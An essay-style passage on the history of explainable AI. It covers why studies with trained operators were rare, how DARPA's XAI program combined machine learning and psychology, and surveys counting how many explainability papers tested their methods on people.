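A researcher who knows the human-factors literature still has to decide whether to act on it. It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to test an explanation on trained operators, because the events that matter most are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone takes a bad turn once in every 50 flights and that each flight lasts 40 minutes. An operator would have to watch for about 33 hours, on average, to see one bad turn. For 30 operators, that comes to 1,000 hours, not counting training. A comparison group of the same size that sees no explanations would double the total.

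The researcher could cut the 1,000 hours to 100 by staging a bad turn once in every five flights. But people who expect trouble every few hours watch a screen differently from people who have seen none for weeks. Bainbridge was concerned with operators for whom almost nothing happens, so a shorter study can remove the problem it is supposed to investigate.

A computed test avoids this difficulty. Even at LIME's ten minutes per image, a researcher could produce 100 explanations in under 17 hours on one unattended machine, then change the algorithm and repeat the test the next day.

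Published evidence on cost supports the same conclusion but includes no prices. Hoffman mentioned the time that work with participants takes, as did Doshi-Velez and Kim. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of studies in which people use AI explanations recruit non-experts, who are easier to find and pay. The survey also notes that people's expertise can affect the results, so the savings may lead to wrong answers. Researchers may also have chosen non-experts for other reasons, such as believing that expertise did not matter.

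### Deadlines and reviewers

Grudin pointed out that in American computer science, highly selective conferences have replaced journals as the final place of publication for most research. The main machine-learning conferences are held every year with deadlines in different seasons, so a team can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere within months. Getting permission to observe drone operators at an air base could take longer than that. A doctoral student who needs several papers to find a job therefore has a reason to choose a computed test over a study of operators. How much this affected explainable AI is conjecture, since nobody appears to have asked researchers why they left such studies out or tracked what happened to those who attempted them.

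The evidence on what reviewers accept is better. Most of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified proposed new methods, and few included user studies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers the trial-and-error learning often used to train drones and robots, reports that 55 of 238 papers tested their method on users. Reviewers clearly do not require such tests. But these papers were all published, so they don't show whether adding a user study would have helped or hurt a submission.

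If a human-factors researcher carefully tested an existing heat-map method on 30 radiologists but proposed no new algorithm, reviewers at machine-learning conferences might see no contribution. Human-factors journals would welcome the study, but few machine-learning researchers read them. These are guesses, though the large share of accepted conference papers that propose new methods is consistent with the guess about reviewers.

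On the human-factors side, Grote called her colleagues "rather timid" about making strong recommendations on new technology, because they want their methods and evidence to meet the highest standards. They guard mainly against reporting an effect that is really due to chance. Grote argued that dismissing a real effect because the evidence is not yet strong enough can be worse when technology changes quickly, since companies will have already built the product by the time researchers are sure.

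### Testing the explanation

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study users for a living, and their field began at a conference that human-factors specialists helped to run, yet they drifted away from human factors. Separate employers, separate journals and different kinds of user can explain this, but programmers' faulty intuitions about other people cannot. The argument that AI researchers built explanations for themselves therefore covers only one side of the separation, since it would lead us to expect researchers who care about users to have found human factors.

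The structural account also implies that human-factors researchers would neglect AI in turn, and they did. Grote looked through recent years of *Ergonomics* and found few papers that treated AI as something that learns and changes. Even a much-discussed 2019 article on self-driving cars, by the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock, focused more on familiar problems of supervisory control than on the opacity of neural networks. The argument about AI researchers' intuitions gives no reason to expect this neglect. The 1993 and 1997 conferences also support the structural account, because human-factors researchers came when governments were paying and left afterwards, though two meetings are a small sample.

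But the history suggests that attitudes also played a part. In 1985 Newell, one of the founders of AI, and Card wrote that classical human factors had "all the earmarks of second-class status". Card later recalled that in 1986 he had changed the CHI conference's call for papers to emphasize computer science because he was afraid the field "would just become human factors again". So at least one influential person wanted the separation and worked for it. Relations between AI and HCI were not much better. Lieberman (2009) complained that HCI researchers unfairly regarded AI as unreliable, while AI researchers unfairly regarded interfaces as merely cosmetic.

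The account can also excuse too much. The cost of a study explains why few people ran experiments with trained operators, but not why AI researchers neglected existing work. Lee and See's review of trust in automation is 31 pages long, and an AI researcher could have read it in an afternoon and changed her claims accordingly. If cost were the main obstacle, studies with paid online workers should also have been common and only studies with operators rare. *Why Should I Trust You?* shows that machine-learning researchers could run several inexpensive experiments in one project, yet *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports how seldom others did.

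Reviewers also complicate this excuse, because they set the incentives and are mostly machine-learning researchers themselves. They may accept an explanation method without a test on users because they share the authors' sense of what a good explanation looks like. The researchers' own intuitions, which Miller and colleagues blamed, could then be part of the incentive structure. A young researcher may know that her method needs testing on doctors but leave the test out because nobody will ask for it. The incentives are a real constraint on her, but the field as a whole could change them.

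Human-factors researchers also had choices in how they worked. Besides timidity, Grote listed reasons that others have given for the field's small influence, including slowness to keep up with technology, reluctance to accept that companies put economics first, and methods too complex to be practical. She quoted Colleen Emmenegger and Donald Norman's remark that their field has great potential and that the problem is "it has long had great potential". A purely structural explanation therefore leaves out faults that some human-factors researchers see in their own field.

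If separate funders and different rewards kept the fields apart, a funder who paid both professions to work on the same systems and required tests with users should have brought them together for as long as the money lasted. The other explanations don't imply this. DARPA's explainable-AI program came close to such an experiment.

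## How DARPA's program combined machine learning and psychology

From May 2017 to May 2021, DARPA's explainable-AI program paid machine-learning researchers, interface designers and psychologists to work on the same problem, and required them to test their systems on people. The program's first manager, David Gunning, had master's degrees in both computer science and cognitive psychology.

### Two kinds of team

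In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) required every developer team to have one lead in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction. Each team had to deliver both an explainable model and an interface that presented the explanations to a user. He expected 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year.

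Gunning expected only one team, probably from universities, to work on the psychology of explanation, and he called its work primarily theoretical. The team would summarize existing theories, advise the developers and the program's evaluator, and then turn the theories into a computational model, software that predicts how good an explanation is and how well it will work. This resembles the turn-key model of people that, according to Marc Steinberg, engineers kept asking human-factors researchers for.

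The rule about HCI leads meant that a group of algorithm researchers could not win the money alone. Gunning wanted HCI "in the broadest sense", in which he included cognitive science and mental models, and he wanted psychological theories of explanation. But he did not ask for human factors. His slides and the notes beneath them do not mention the field, nor do they mention supervisory control, situation awareness or workload, although his intended users were intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles.

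The funded program kept to this plan. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 developer teams, one psychology team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator. Three developer teams (Berkeley, UCLA and Charles River Analytics) worked on both of the program's problem areas, data analysis and autonomy. Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and PARC worked only on autonomy. The other five (SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers and two Texas universities) worked only on data analysis.

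Gunning and Aha, who ran the program, knew the history of expert systems that Clancey and Hoffman accuse the field of forgetting. They wrote that early AI systems could trace their own reasoning, but that a summary of a system's inner workings had not proved a sufficient explanation. They also said that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because the team was interested in how people explain things to each other.

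### The five measures

Gunning's briefing set out how the evaluator might judge an explanation.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the whole model, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions |
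| Trust assessment | Whether users will trust and use the system appropriately in future |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Whether users can find errors, correct them and go on training the system |

A human-factors researcher would recognize most of this list. Lee and See wrote about appropriate trust, and a user who can predict what a machine will do next has reached the third level of situation awareness in Endsley's model. But the list leaves out the burden on the user, such as workload and response time, which human-factors experiments on transparency routinely measure.

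Correctability was the program's closest equivalent to directability, the user's power to redirect a machine, which Christoffersen and Woods had treated as equal in importance to observability. Gunning made it optional by putting "perhaps" after the item about correcting the system's mistakes in his list of what explanations should do for users. By 2019 it was even less prominent. Gunning and Aha still showed it as extra credit in a diagram, but left it out of their table of measurement categories. The table kept the other four categories and added one for an explanation's "goodness" against preset criteria.

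The program's leaders, Gunning and Aha, wrote that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users and so must be tested in psychological experiments. They planned four conditions, in which users would work with the system and its full explanations, the system with partial explanations, the system without explanations, or an ordinary state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. The partial condition lets researchers tell which features of an explanation help, and it partly addresses Hoffman's complaint about the first, cruder experimental plans.

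### Explanation after the mission

In the data-analysis problem, a system would flag items in a large collection of images, video and text, and an analyst would decide which to report and which were false alarms. In the autonomy problem, a system would learn to fly simulated missions and an operator would work with it. In Gunning's briefing, the system would explain its actions in an after-action review, and the operator would then decide which tasks to delegate to it in future.

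The operator of the supply drone therefore learns the next morning why it swung west around the ridge, and can then decide whether to send it into those mountains again. While it was turning, she had only what her display showed her. In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, the program's explanations would help with learning and the next round of planning. Gunning's definition of the autonomy problem left out monitoring and intervening, the two stages on which human-factors researchers had done most of their work on attention and takeover.

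He did not give his reasons, but there are good ones. An explanation that takes minutes to compute, as LIME's did for images, is useless to someone with seconds to act. Deciding which missions a drone can be trusted with is also a serious decision, and the operator can make it without hurry. Still, the choice removed most of the reasons a machine-learning team would have had to consult an expert on vigilance or takeover times.

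The test problems then moved further from operators' work. Gunning let developers propose their own problems for the first phase and planned common ones for the second. He wrote in his notes that "surrogate users", people standing in for analysts and operators, would test the systems. By 2019 the six teams working on autonomy had chosen mostly games, simulated driving and robots. Their choices included the strategy game StarCraft II, old Atari games and *Grand Theft Auto*. Only PARC's project, COGLE, used a drone simulator, and Gunning and Aha wrote that drone operators and analysts would evaluate COGLE.

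Games are useful for this kind of research because they are cheap to run, the researcher controls every event, and experienced players are easy to find and really are experts. But players face no consequences for being wrong, and games don't reproduce the experience of being hours into a quiet shift.

### The psychology team's timetable

According to Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, the psychology team's four main members were himself, Robert Hoffman of the Florida institute, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Their task was to formulate psychological models of explanation and present them to the AI researchers. All four were closer to the study of people at work than Gunning's wording required. Klein specialized in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real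 jobs, and Gunning and Aha used that term as the heading for the team's whole contribution.

The schedule shows how much of the psychologists' work could reach the developers in time. Gunning's 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave the deadlines and the dates of the first meetings.

| Date | Psychology team | Developer teams |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Begins summarizing theories | Begin building systems |
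| November 2017 | Interim report on theories due | Report progress |
| May 2018 | Final report on theories due | Demonstrate first prototypes |
| Fall 2018 | At work on its model of explanation | First formal evaluations |
| May 2019 | Computational model due | Refine systems for the next evaluation |
| May 2021 | Model software due | Software toolkits due |

The final report on what psychologists know about explanation was due in the same month that the developers showed their first prototypes, so the developers could not wait for it before building them. They had committed themselves even earlier, because Gunning had asked every applicant to describe its machine-learning method, interface approach and development sequence in the proposal. As a result, 11 teams already had plans for providing explanations when the psychologists started reading.

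Later changes could still have come from the interim report or conversation at the program's meetings, or during the 30-month second phase. The psychologists also published two essays in 2017, one by Hoffman and Klein on the theoretical foundations of explanation and one by the two of them with Mueller on the experimental evidence. The long review by Mueller and colleagues, with the running title *DARPA XAI Literature Review*, appeared publicly in February 2019, after the first evaluations. It was a reference work with some sixty pages of bibliography and a chapter on testing systems with human participants, and its stated purpose was to distill the key ideas relevant to the program.

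The plan for the computational model was the weakest point. In his briefing, Gunning told the psychology team to validate the model against the developers' results from the second phase, and said the government's evaluator would not test it. The psychologists therefore depended on data from the developers' finished systems, while the developers could finish their work without the model. The 2017 update still listed a computational model among the deliverables. Two years later, Gunning and Aha's schedule had the team developing a "theoretical" model and delivering a "final model of explanation", and no longer called it computational. They did not comment on the change, which may reflect a sensible judgment that nobody knew enough to write such software.

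The psychologists had more influence on the evaluation. In their model, an explanation revises the user's mental model of the system. A better mental model improves her performance on the task and changes her initial, uninformed trust or mistrust into appropriate trust, which lets her use the system appropriately. Researchers can test each step. They can check the explanation against criteria for goodness, ask whether the user is satisfied, test whether she understands, and measure how well she does. Gunning and Aha reported that the Naval Research Laboratory wrote its evaluation framework with the psychology team's help, gave it to the developers as a template for their first experiments, and was using the model to test their systems.

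Four of Gunning's five measures correspond to steps in this chain, and he had listed them before DARPA hired any psychologists. The team therefore made an existing framework more systematic and supplied ways to measure each part, including rating scales that researchers still use. This work was useful, but the team did not design what developers built. Much of its practical advice came late. Clancey lists its 2021 technical report on how to assess people and AI working together, which came out in the program's last year, and a 2023 paper on the minimum rigor that such assessments need.

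### Cognitive engineers on a developer team

One of the developers also brought human-factors expertise into the program. The 2017 update lists Emilie Roth, who later chaired the National Academies panel, as a member of the Charles River Analytics team through her firm, Roth Cognitive Engineering. Gunning and Aha wrote that the team based its interface on HCI and on design principles from cognitive systems engineering.

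The system, called CAMEL, explained a network with a causal model built from experiments on it. The researchers looked for how the network represented concepts that a person would use, then systematically included or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. CAMEL turned the resulting model into a short narrative for the user. For a network that detects pedestrians, the narrative might attribute a detection mainly to something leg-shaped near the ground. This fits two of the lessons in Miller's survey, because the narrative gives causes and only a few of them.

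In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation interface on 22 people who had to classify images of pedestrians. Roth and machine-learning researchers from the company were among the co-authors. Participants who used the interface trusted the system more and accepted it more readily, but they were no better at predicting what it would do.

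With 22 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, and Tittle and colleagues said they needed better ways to assess people's mental models. Taken at face value, though, the result counts against expecting human-factors expertise to fix explanations, because an explanation that raises users' trust in a system without helping them predict it has mostly persuaded them rather than informed them. The team presented the study at a conference on naturalistic decision making, where the audience already knew this. A machine-learning researcher looking for evidence on explanations in 2019 would probably not have seen the study.

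### Oregon State's saliency and reward study

The Oregon State team ran one of the program's most carefully reported series of experiments. It started by comparing two kinds of explanation for a software agent that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and repeatedly chose which quadrant to attack.

One explanation was a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. The other showed the rewards the agent expected, broken down by type. An agent of this kind picks the action with the highest expected total score, and the researcher can train it to keep the components of that total separate:

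Q(a) = Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … + Qₙ(a)

Here Q(a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a, and each Qᵢ is the part that comes from one type of reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 70 points for damaging the enemy and −30 for damage to itself if it attacks the northwest, a total of 40. If it attacks the southeast, it expects 45 and −10, a total of 35. It attacks the northwest, and a player who sees the four bars can tell that it accepted more damage to itself in return for more points for damaging the enemy. The bars use the agent's own numbers to show why it chose one action over another, which Miller considered central to explanation.

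*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which had 124 participants with no training in AI. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. After a tutorial, participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent, then saw the actual decision and any explanation, and commented. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these accounts with a rubric.

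The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better accounts than the group that saw none (p = 0.005), according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the first report of the study. To separate the effects of the two kinds of explanation, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and the bars made a significant difference. The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence was therefore weaker for saliency maps, the most popular kind of explanation in machine learning, though the study does not show that they were useless.

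The prediction results were less clear. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody improved noticeably over the 14 decisions. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) concluded in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no single explanation suited all participants and situations.

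The team then changed its mind twice about what the problem was. It first suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. The researchers built a new agent that learned to predict what would happen next and chose its moves by searching a tree of possibilities, and they showed users parts of this tree. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw parts of the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw an agent that did not look ahead.

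The researchers also noticed that these students had to invent a way of working through the explanations while trying to understand the agent. So the team adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In Oregon State's version, a facilitator first explains the game and the agent's goal. For each stretch of play, the user says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why it happened and says what they would change. At the end, the user draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

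The final experiment gave all participants the same explanations and gave only some of them the procedure. The participants knew strategy games but not AI, and they had to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those with the procedure filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten real flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct. (With only ten flaws to find, at least three of those 13.2 reports, on average, must have been repeats or false alarms.)

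The first experiment varied the explanation and found none clearly best, while the last varied the way people worked with the explanation and found a large effect. This contrast is the clearest result for the argument between the two fields. Cognitive engineers such as Woods had long argued that the person and the machine should be designed as one unit. Dodge and colleagues reached a similar view from their own data. They came to see explaining an AI system as a form of education, and doubted that an explanation is something to hand over to a user. Hoffman had made the same criticism of the program's AI researchers at the start.

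None of the 19 references in Dodge and colleagues' account is to the psychology team's work or to research on supervisory control or trust in automation. They cited the Army's after-action reviews, Bloom's classification of levels of learning, and HCI research. The article is short, so a missing reference proves little, and Oregon State's HCI researchers may have learned from the psychologists in meetings. But they seem to have been able to discover what they needed by testing people, and their article does not show what part the psychologists' advice played.

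### What 12,700 participants showed

In 2021 Gunning published a retrospective on the program with Vorm, Wang and Matt Turek, who had also led it. Turek presented the program's main results that July. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, he counted about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Some 10,800 were unsupervised, meaning they guided themselves through the experiment, as workers on Mechanical Turk do. A researcher guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call. On average, each of the 11 teams had fewer than 1,200 participants, about 170 of them guided by a researcher.

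This was a lot of testing for explainable AI, where the best-known experiment on LIME had 27 participants. But "supervised" refers only to how the sessions were run. Turek's totals don't show how many of the 1,900 supervised participants did the kind of work the system was built for, and Oregon State chose the 124 participants in its first study for their lack of AI training.

Gunning's first lesson, which reflects well on the program, is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions. But preference was the weakest of his measures, and the Charles River study had already shown that people can like and trust a system more without understanding it better. The other lessons are more useful because most set limits.

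Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Interpreting them took mental effort, which could make users perform worse. These findings conflict in practice because users don't know beforehand which outputs are wrong. A designer who wants an explanation to be available when it matters must show one every time, so users spend effort reading explanations even when they don't help. Human-factors researchers had measured workload in their studies of transparency because of this effort. DARPA's program left workload off its list of measures in 2016, but its results showed that workload mattered.

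Turek also reported that measures of an explanation's effect can change over time. Most participants in the program took part once and alone, so their first impressions of an explanation may differ from what an operator would think of it after months of use.

The last lesson concerned advice from users. Researchers at Berkeley let users give a self-driving system rules in plain text, which could supply knowledge about the world that the algorithm had missed. According to Turek's slides, this advice improved both safety and trust, and it raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The system let users correct it, as Gunning had hoped when he made correctability an optional fifth measure, and gave them some of the directability that Christoffersen and Woods had wanted in 2002. The study again measured trust, which doesn't show whether users trusted the system when they should.

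One study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare involved the right experts, radiologists, in testing a system that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. The system explained each output with examples from its training data, some that it had learned to call a collapsed lung and some that it had not. An algorithm chose the examples that would best teach a viewer why the system had decided as it did. Radiologists who used it could predict the system's answer more accurately than they could predict the condition itself. They had therefore learned something about the system that an emergency doctor does not learn from a heat map. The result does not show whether they made better diagnoses, and they would still need to know when the system was wrong.

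Other successes that Turek chose had less to do with end users. Berkeley used explanation algorithms to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and had the classifier correct itself. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, without anyone having to read an explanation. Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker has tampered with, and a person using it did better than automated detectors alone. By 2021 Turek listed developers and policymakers as users of explanations, alongside the end users Gunning had aimed the program at. This broader list is realistic, but it also shows where the methods were easiest to use.

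Researchers in the program found that many agents that appeared to play well were so brittle that there was nothing coherent to explain. Human-factors research would not have produced this finding, which supports the argument that someone has to find out what a model computes before anyone can design an explanation for its users.

### Integrated, or added alongside?

On one reading, DARPA made a serious attempt to integrate machine learning and psychology. It paid for an HCI lead on every developer team, did not accept computed scores as a substitute for testing with people, and involved psychologists in the evaluation that every team had to pass. The program's results also changed minds. The best example is Oregon State's team, which began by comparing two kinds of picture and ended by redesigning how people work with an AI system.

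DARPA arguably added psychology alongside machine learning rather than combining the two. It hired one team of psychologists and 11 teams of developers, described the psychologists' work as theoretical, and scheduled their report for the month the prototypes were due. The program's announcement required developers to settle their algorithms and interfaces in their proposals. Most of the first systems could have looked much the same if the psychologists had delivered nothing until 2019.

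DARPA's explainable AI program combined machine learning and psychology in its evaluation, where the psychologists arrived early enough and had an official role, and in a few developer teams that had the right people. It did not combine them in the original design of most systems, because the timetable made that nearly impossible. Showing that the psychology team had deeper influence would require a system whose designers abandoned a method on the team's advice, and the published accounts of the program by Gunning, Aha and Turek do not describe one. Those accounts are summaries by the program's own leaders, so they are unlikely to dwell on advice that developers ignored, but they may also miss influence that happened in conversation.

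The program also gives narrow support to the idea that funding had kept the professions apart, since people came together to the extent that the contract required it. DARPA required HCI leads, which it got, and a psychology team, which turned out to be very good. It did not require experts on how operators monitor machines, who joined only where somebody happened to bring them, as Charles River did with Roth and the psychology team did with Klein and Hoffman. Because the autonomy problem called for explanations after the mission, few developers would have noticed that they lacked this expertise.

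Other researchers adopted the program's name more readily than its methods. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of interfaces for presenting explanations to users, credits DARPA with first formalizing explainable AI in 2017. It also repeats the complaint that most research relies on researchers' own intuition of a good explanation and treats the subject mainly as an algorithmic problem. The studies it cites for this complaint date from 2018 to 2021, when the program was still running, so they do not rule out a later effect.

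## How much human research reached explainable AI papers

DARPA required its teams to test explanations on people, and about 12,700 participants took part. Most explainable-AI researchers had no such requirement. Several groups have tried to count how often these researchers drew on research about people or tested their methods on people. The published shares range from under 1% to nearly 30%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

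### The 2017 scan

Miller and colleagues made an early count in the same workshop paper in which they accused AI researchers of building explanations for themselves. They used a reading list from the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organizers, who included David Aha of DARPA's program, had asked people to send in related papers, so the list reflected what some of the field thought relevant. Miller and colleagues had added nothing to it. From its 23 entries, they excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation and five others they judged off topic, leaving 17.

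Miller and colleagues scored each of the 17 papers from 0 to 2 for its use of social science. A paper got 1 if it cited at least one work mainly about how people explain things and based on data from human experiments. It got 2 if it also described an algorithm, derived from such work, for producing explanations. Eleven papers scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The researchers left the last paper unscored because they could not find one of the works it cited.

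In their text, Miller and colleagues say that four papers referenced relevant social science and that "only one of them" truly built a model on it, which implies that the one was among the four. But the paper-by-paper scores in the appendix match the table, so the right total is five. Four papers cited the research without building on it, and they credited a fifth with building on it.

Even that one is doubtful. It is a 2005 survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which programs solve new problems by adapting old solutions. Miller and colleagues exempted it from their testing score because, as a survey, it presented no algorithm to test. But under their own rule, only papers that describe an algorithm can score a 2, so a strict reader would find no on-topic paper that deserved one. The five papers also come from only three sets of authors, and none proposed a way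 to explain a neural network. Two are on explaining the plans of robots and other agents, two are on case-based reasoning, and the fifth is Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for evaluating explanations.

For testing, a paper got 1 if its own evaluation used data from studies of human behavior and 0 if it did not. Three papers that were surveys or position papers were exempt. Four of the other 14 got 1, including the paper on LIME, but none of the four cited the relevant social science. Of the five papers that did cite it, two presented nothing to test and three had not run a test on people. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce no overlap about a third of the time, but the lack of overlap is still a good reason to count reading and testing separately.

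Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative, and it can't support much stronger claims. Even if the 17 papers had been a random sample, the true share that cited social science could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 53%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a later paper, misdescribes the scan as covering 23 papers from the workshop, none with any empirical testing. The papers were on the workshop's reading list, and Miller and colleagues scored five of them, including one that was off topic, as using human data in their evaluations.

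The scoring rule also could not detect human-factors research. The LIME paper cites a study of trust in automation but scored 0 because that study is not about how people explain things. Miller and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ideas from both social science and human factors were not visible enough in the field, though they had evidence only for social science.

An explainable AI paper can cite the psychology of explanation, cite human-factors science, or test its method on people. These are easy to confuse, but a paper can do any one of them without the others.

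### Maps of who cites whom

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped the field from the perspective of human-computer interaction. They chose 104 papers they considered formative and added 261 by searching Scopus, a database of research abstracts, for keywords such as "interpretable", "black box", "transparency" and "explainable". After removing papers that used these words in another sense, such as in work on computer networks, they had 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited the core ones.

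A program placed two core papers close together on the map if many later papers cited both. For example, if Bainbridge's paper was in the core set and researchers who wrote about heat maps often cited it too, it would sit near the heat-map papers. Abdul and colleagues marked off 28 clusters by eye and grouped them into nine communities. An automatic method found 33 clusters, but the extra five were subdivisions of theirs.

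On this map, the new work on interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness had developed mostly apart from older research on recommender systems, software agents and devices that sense what their users are doing. It was also poorly connected to expert systems. Methods from the 2000s for explaining classifiers were closer to expert systems than the new methods were, which fits the complaint by Clancey, Hoffman and Mueller that researchers dropped the earlier lessons. Abdul and colleagues left the cause open. The older techniques might have been obsolete, or the new researchers might have been solving different problems or neglecting past work. Research on extracting rules from neural networks formed another isolated cluster, although it was still active.

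Abdul and colleagues thought that interpretable machine learning was not strongly informed by cognitive psychology. They found a similar gap in their own field, where clusters of papers on interaction design lay far from work on the psychology of explanation. This suggests that algorithm researchers were not the only ones who failed to read psychologists.

Human factors is not one of the nine communities. The closest match is a cluster called "Trust", which Abdul and colleagues illustrated with a 2003 study of how trust affects people's reliance on automation. The map does not show whether citing researchers ignored human factors or whether Abdul and colleagues left it out of the core set, where citations to it would have shown up. Their keywords did not include "automation" or "situation awareness". They added papers by hand when a topic they expected was missing, as with the psychology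 of explanation, but they apparently did not expect human factors, and they did not mention it among the fields they had yet to analyze.

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled a much larger collection of 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. He started with 3,101 papers that had at least two of his keywords in the title or abstract. He checked a random 100 of these, and 99 were about explainable AI. He found more through existing reading lists and by following citations. He then used the subject labels of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to see which fields cited which.

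Within this collection, computer-science papers cited psychology papers more often than the reverse, while medical papers cited computer-science papers far more often than the reverse. Jacovi also found that a growing share of papers had authors from more than one field. By 2022, computer scientists were borrowing from psychologists to some extent. But the citation comparison shows only the direction of borrowing, and would be the same whether 5% or 50% of computer-science papers cited any psychology.

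Jacovi also listed the ten psychology works that the computer-science papers cited most. The tenth is a human-factors classic, "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse", a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley in the journal *Human Factors*. It received 0.4% of all citations to psychology, compared with 1.0% for the top work, which is on the structure and function of explanations. The corresponding list for explainable-AI papers in psychology journals and similar publications includes nothing on automation. Most of its ten titles are about how people explain things to themselves and each other.

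A single title is weak evidence, and the figures have several weaknesses. The 0.4% is a share of citations and does not show how many papers contain one. The ten leading works account for under 7% of the citations to psychology, so over 93% of those citations are to works outside the list. For philosophy, the ten leading works account for 32%. The Semantic Scholar labels in Jacovi's analysis include none for human factors, and research on operators is probably spread across psychology, engineering and computer science. The labels are also unreliable, since two of the ten "psychology" works are technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks.

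Citation counts also miss secondhand influence. Miller's survey of the social science of explanation is classified as computer science, and it is the ninth most cited work in that category. A researcher who learned from the survey that people ask contrastive questions, and cited only Miller, would appear to have used no psychology.

### How many papers tested their explanations on people

Tests on people are easier to count, because a reader can usually tell whether a paper reports one. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues collected 606 papers published at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, about one in five tested it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right.

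The much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* comes from a different procedure. Ashley Suh and three colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with a librarian to search Scopus for English-language papers with "XAI" in the title or abstract, or with a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They excluded surveys and reviews. The search returned 18,254 papers from about a decade.

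A second search kept the 253 papers whose title or abstract had a word for a person ("human", "user" or "end-user") just before a word for a test ("experiment", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback", "interview" and a few others). Three readers scored each paper with Miller and colleagues' rule for testing and dropped 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 109 had not tested their method on people and 128 had. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers from the first search.

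The first problem with this figure is that the second search is too narrow. Its test words do not include "study", so it misses abstracts that mention only a "user study". It also lacks "participants", and would miss a phrase like "tested on 30 radiologists". It requires the person to come before the experiment, so it does not match the LIME abstract's mention of experiments with human subjects.

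Other reviews show that Suh and colleagues must have missed many papers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps alone, and the survey of explainable reinforcement learning found 55 papers with user tests of their methods. If no paper is in both sets, these two areas account for 107 papers, compared with the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in the whole field.

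The 0.7% figure's other weakness is its denominator of 18,254 papers. Many researchers now apply an existing explanation method to data from chemistry or medicine to look for scientific patterns, and they don't claim that an ordinary user will understand the result. Suh and colleagues acknowledged such papers and supposed that they were a small minority, but did not count them. They correctly argued that their conclusion would hold despite a large error, because even ten times as many tested papers would come to only 7%, which would still be a poor record. But 0.7% is only a lower bound on how often people who invent explanation methods test them, and the true rate is probably much higher.

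Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to find the 11% rate of user studies they reported for machine-learning conferences. The model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether the paper claimed to conduct a user study with real humans. The rate stayed between 8.6% and 11.4% at each of six meetings from 2023 to 2025. They also asked the same questions about papers from the 2025 meetings of two conferences in neighboring fields, computer vision and language processing. The rate there was just under 20%, close to Nauta and colleagues' figure, though the samples were small.

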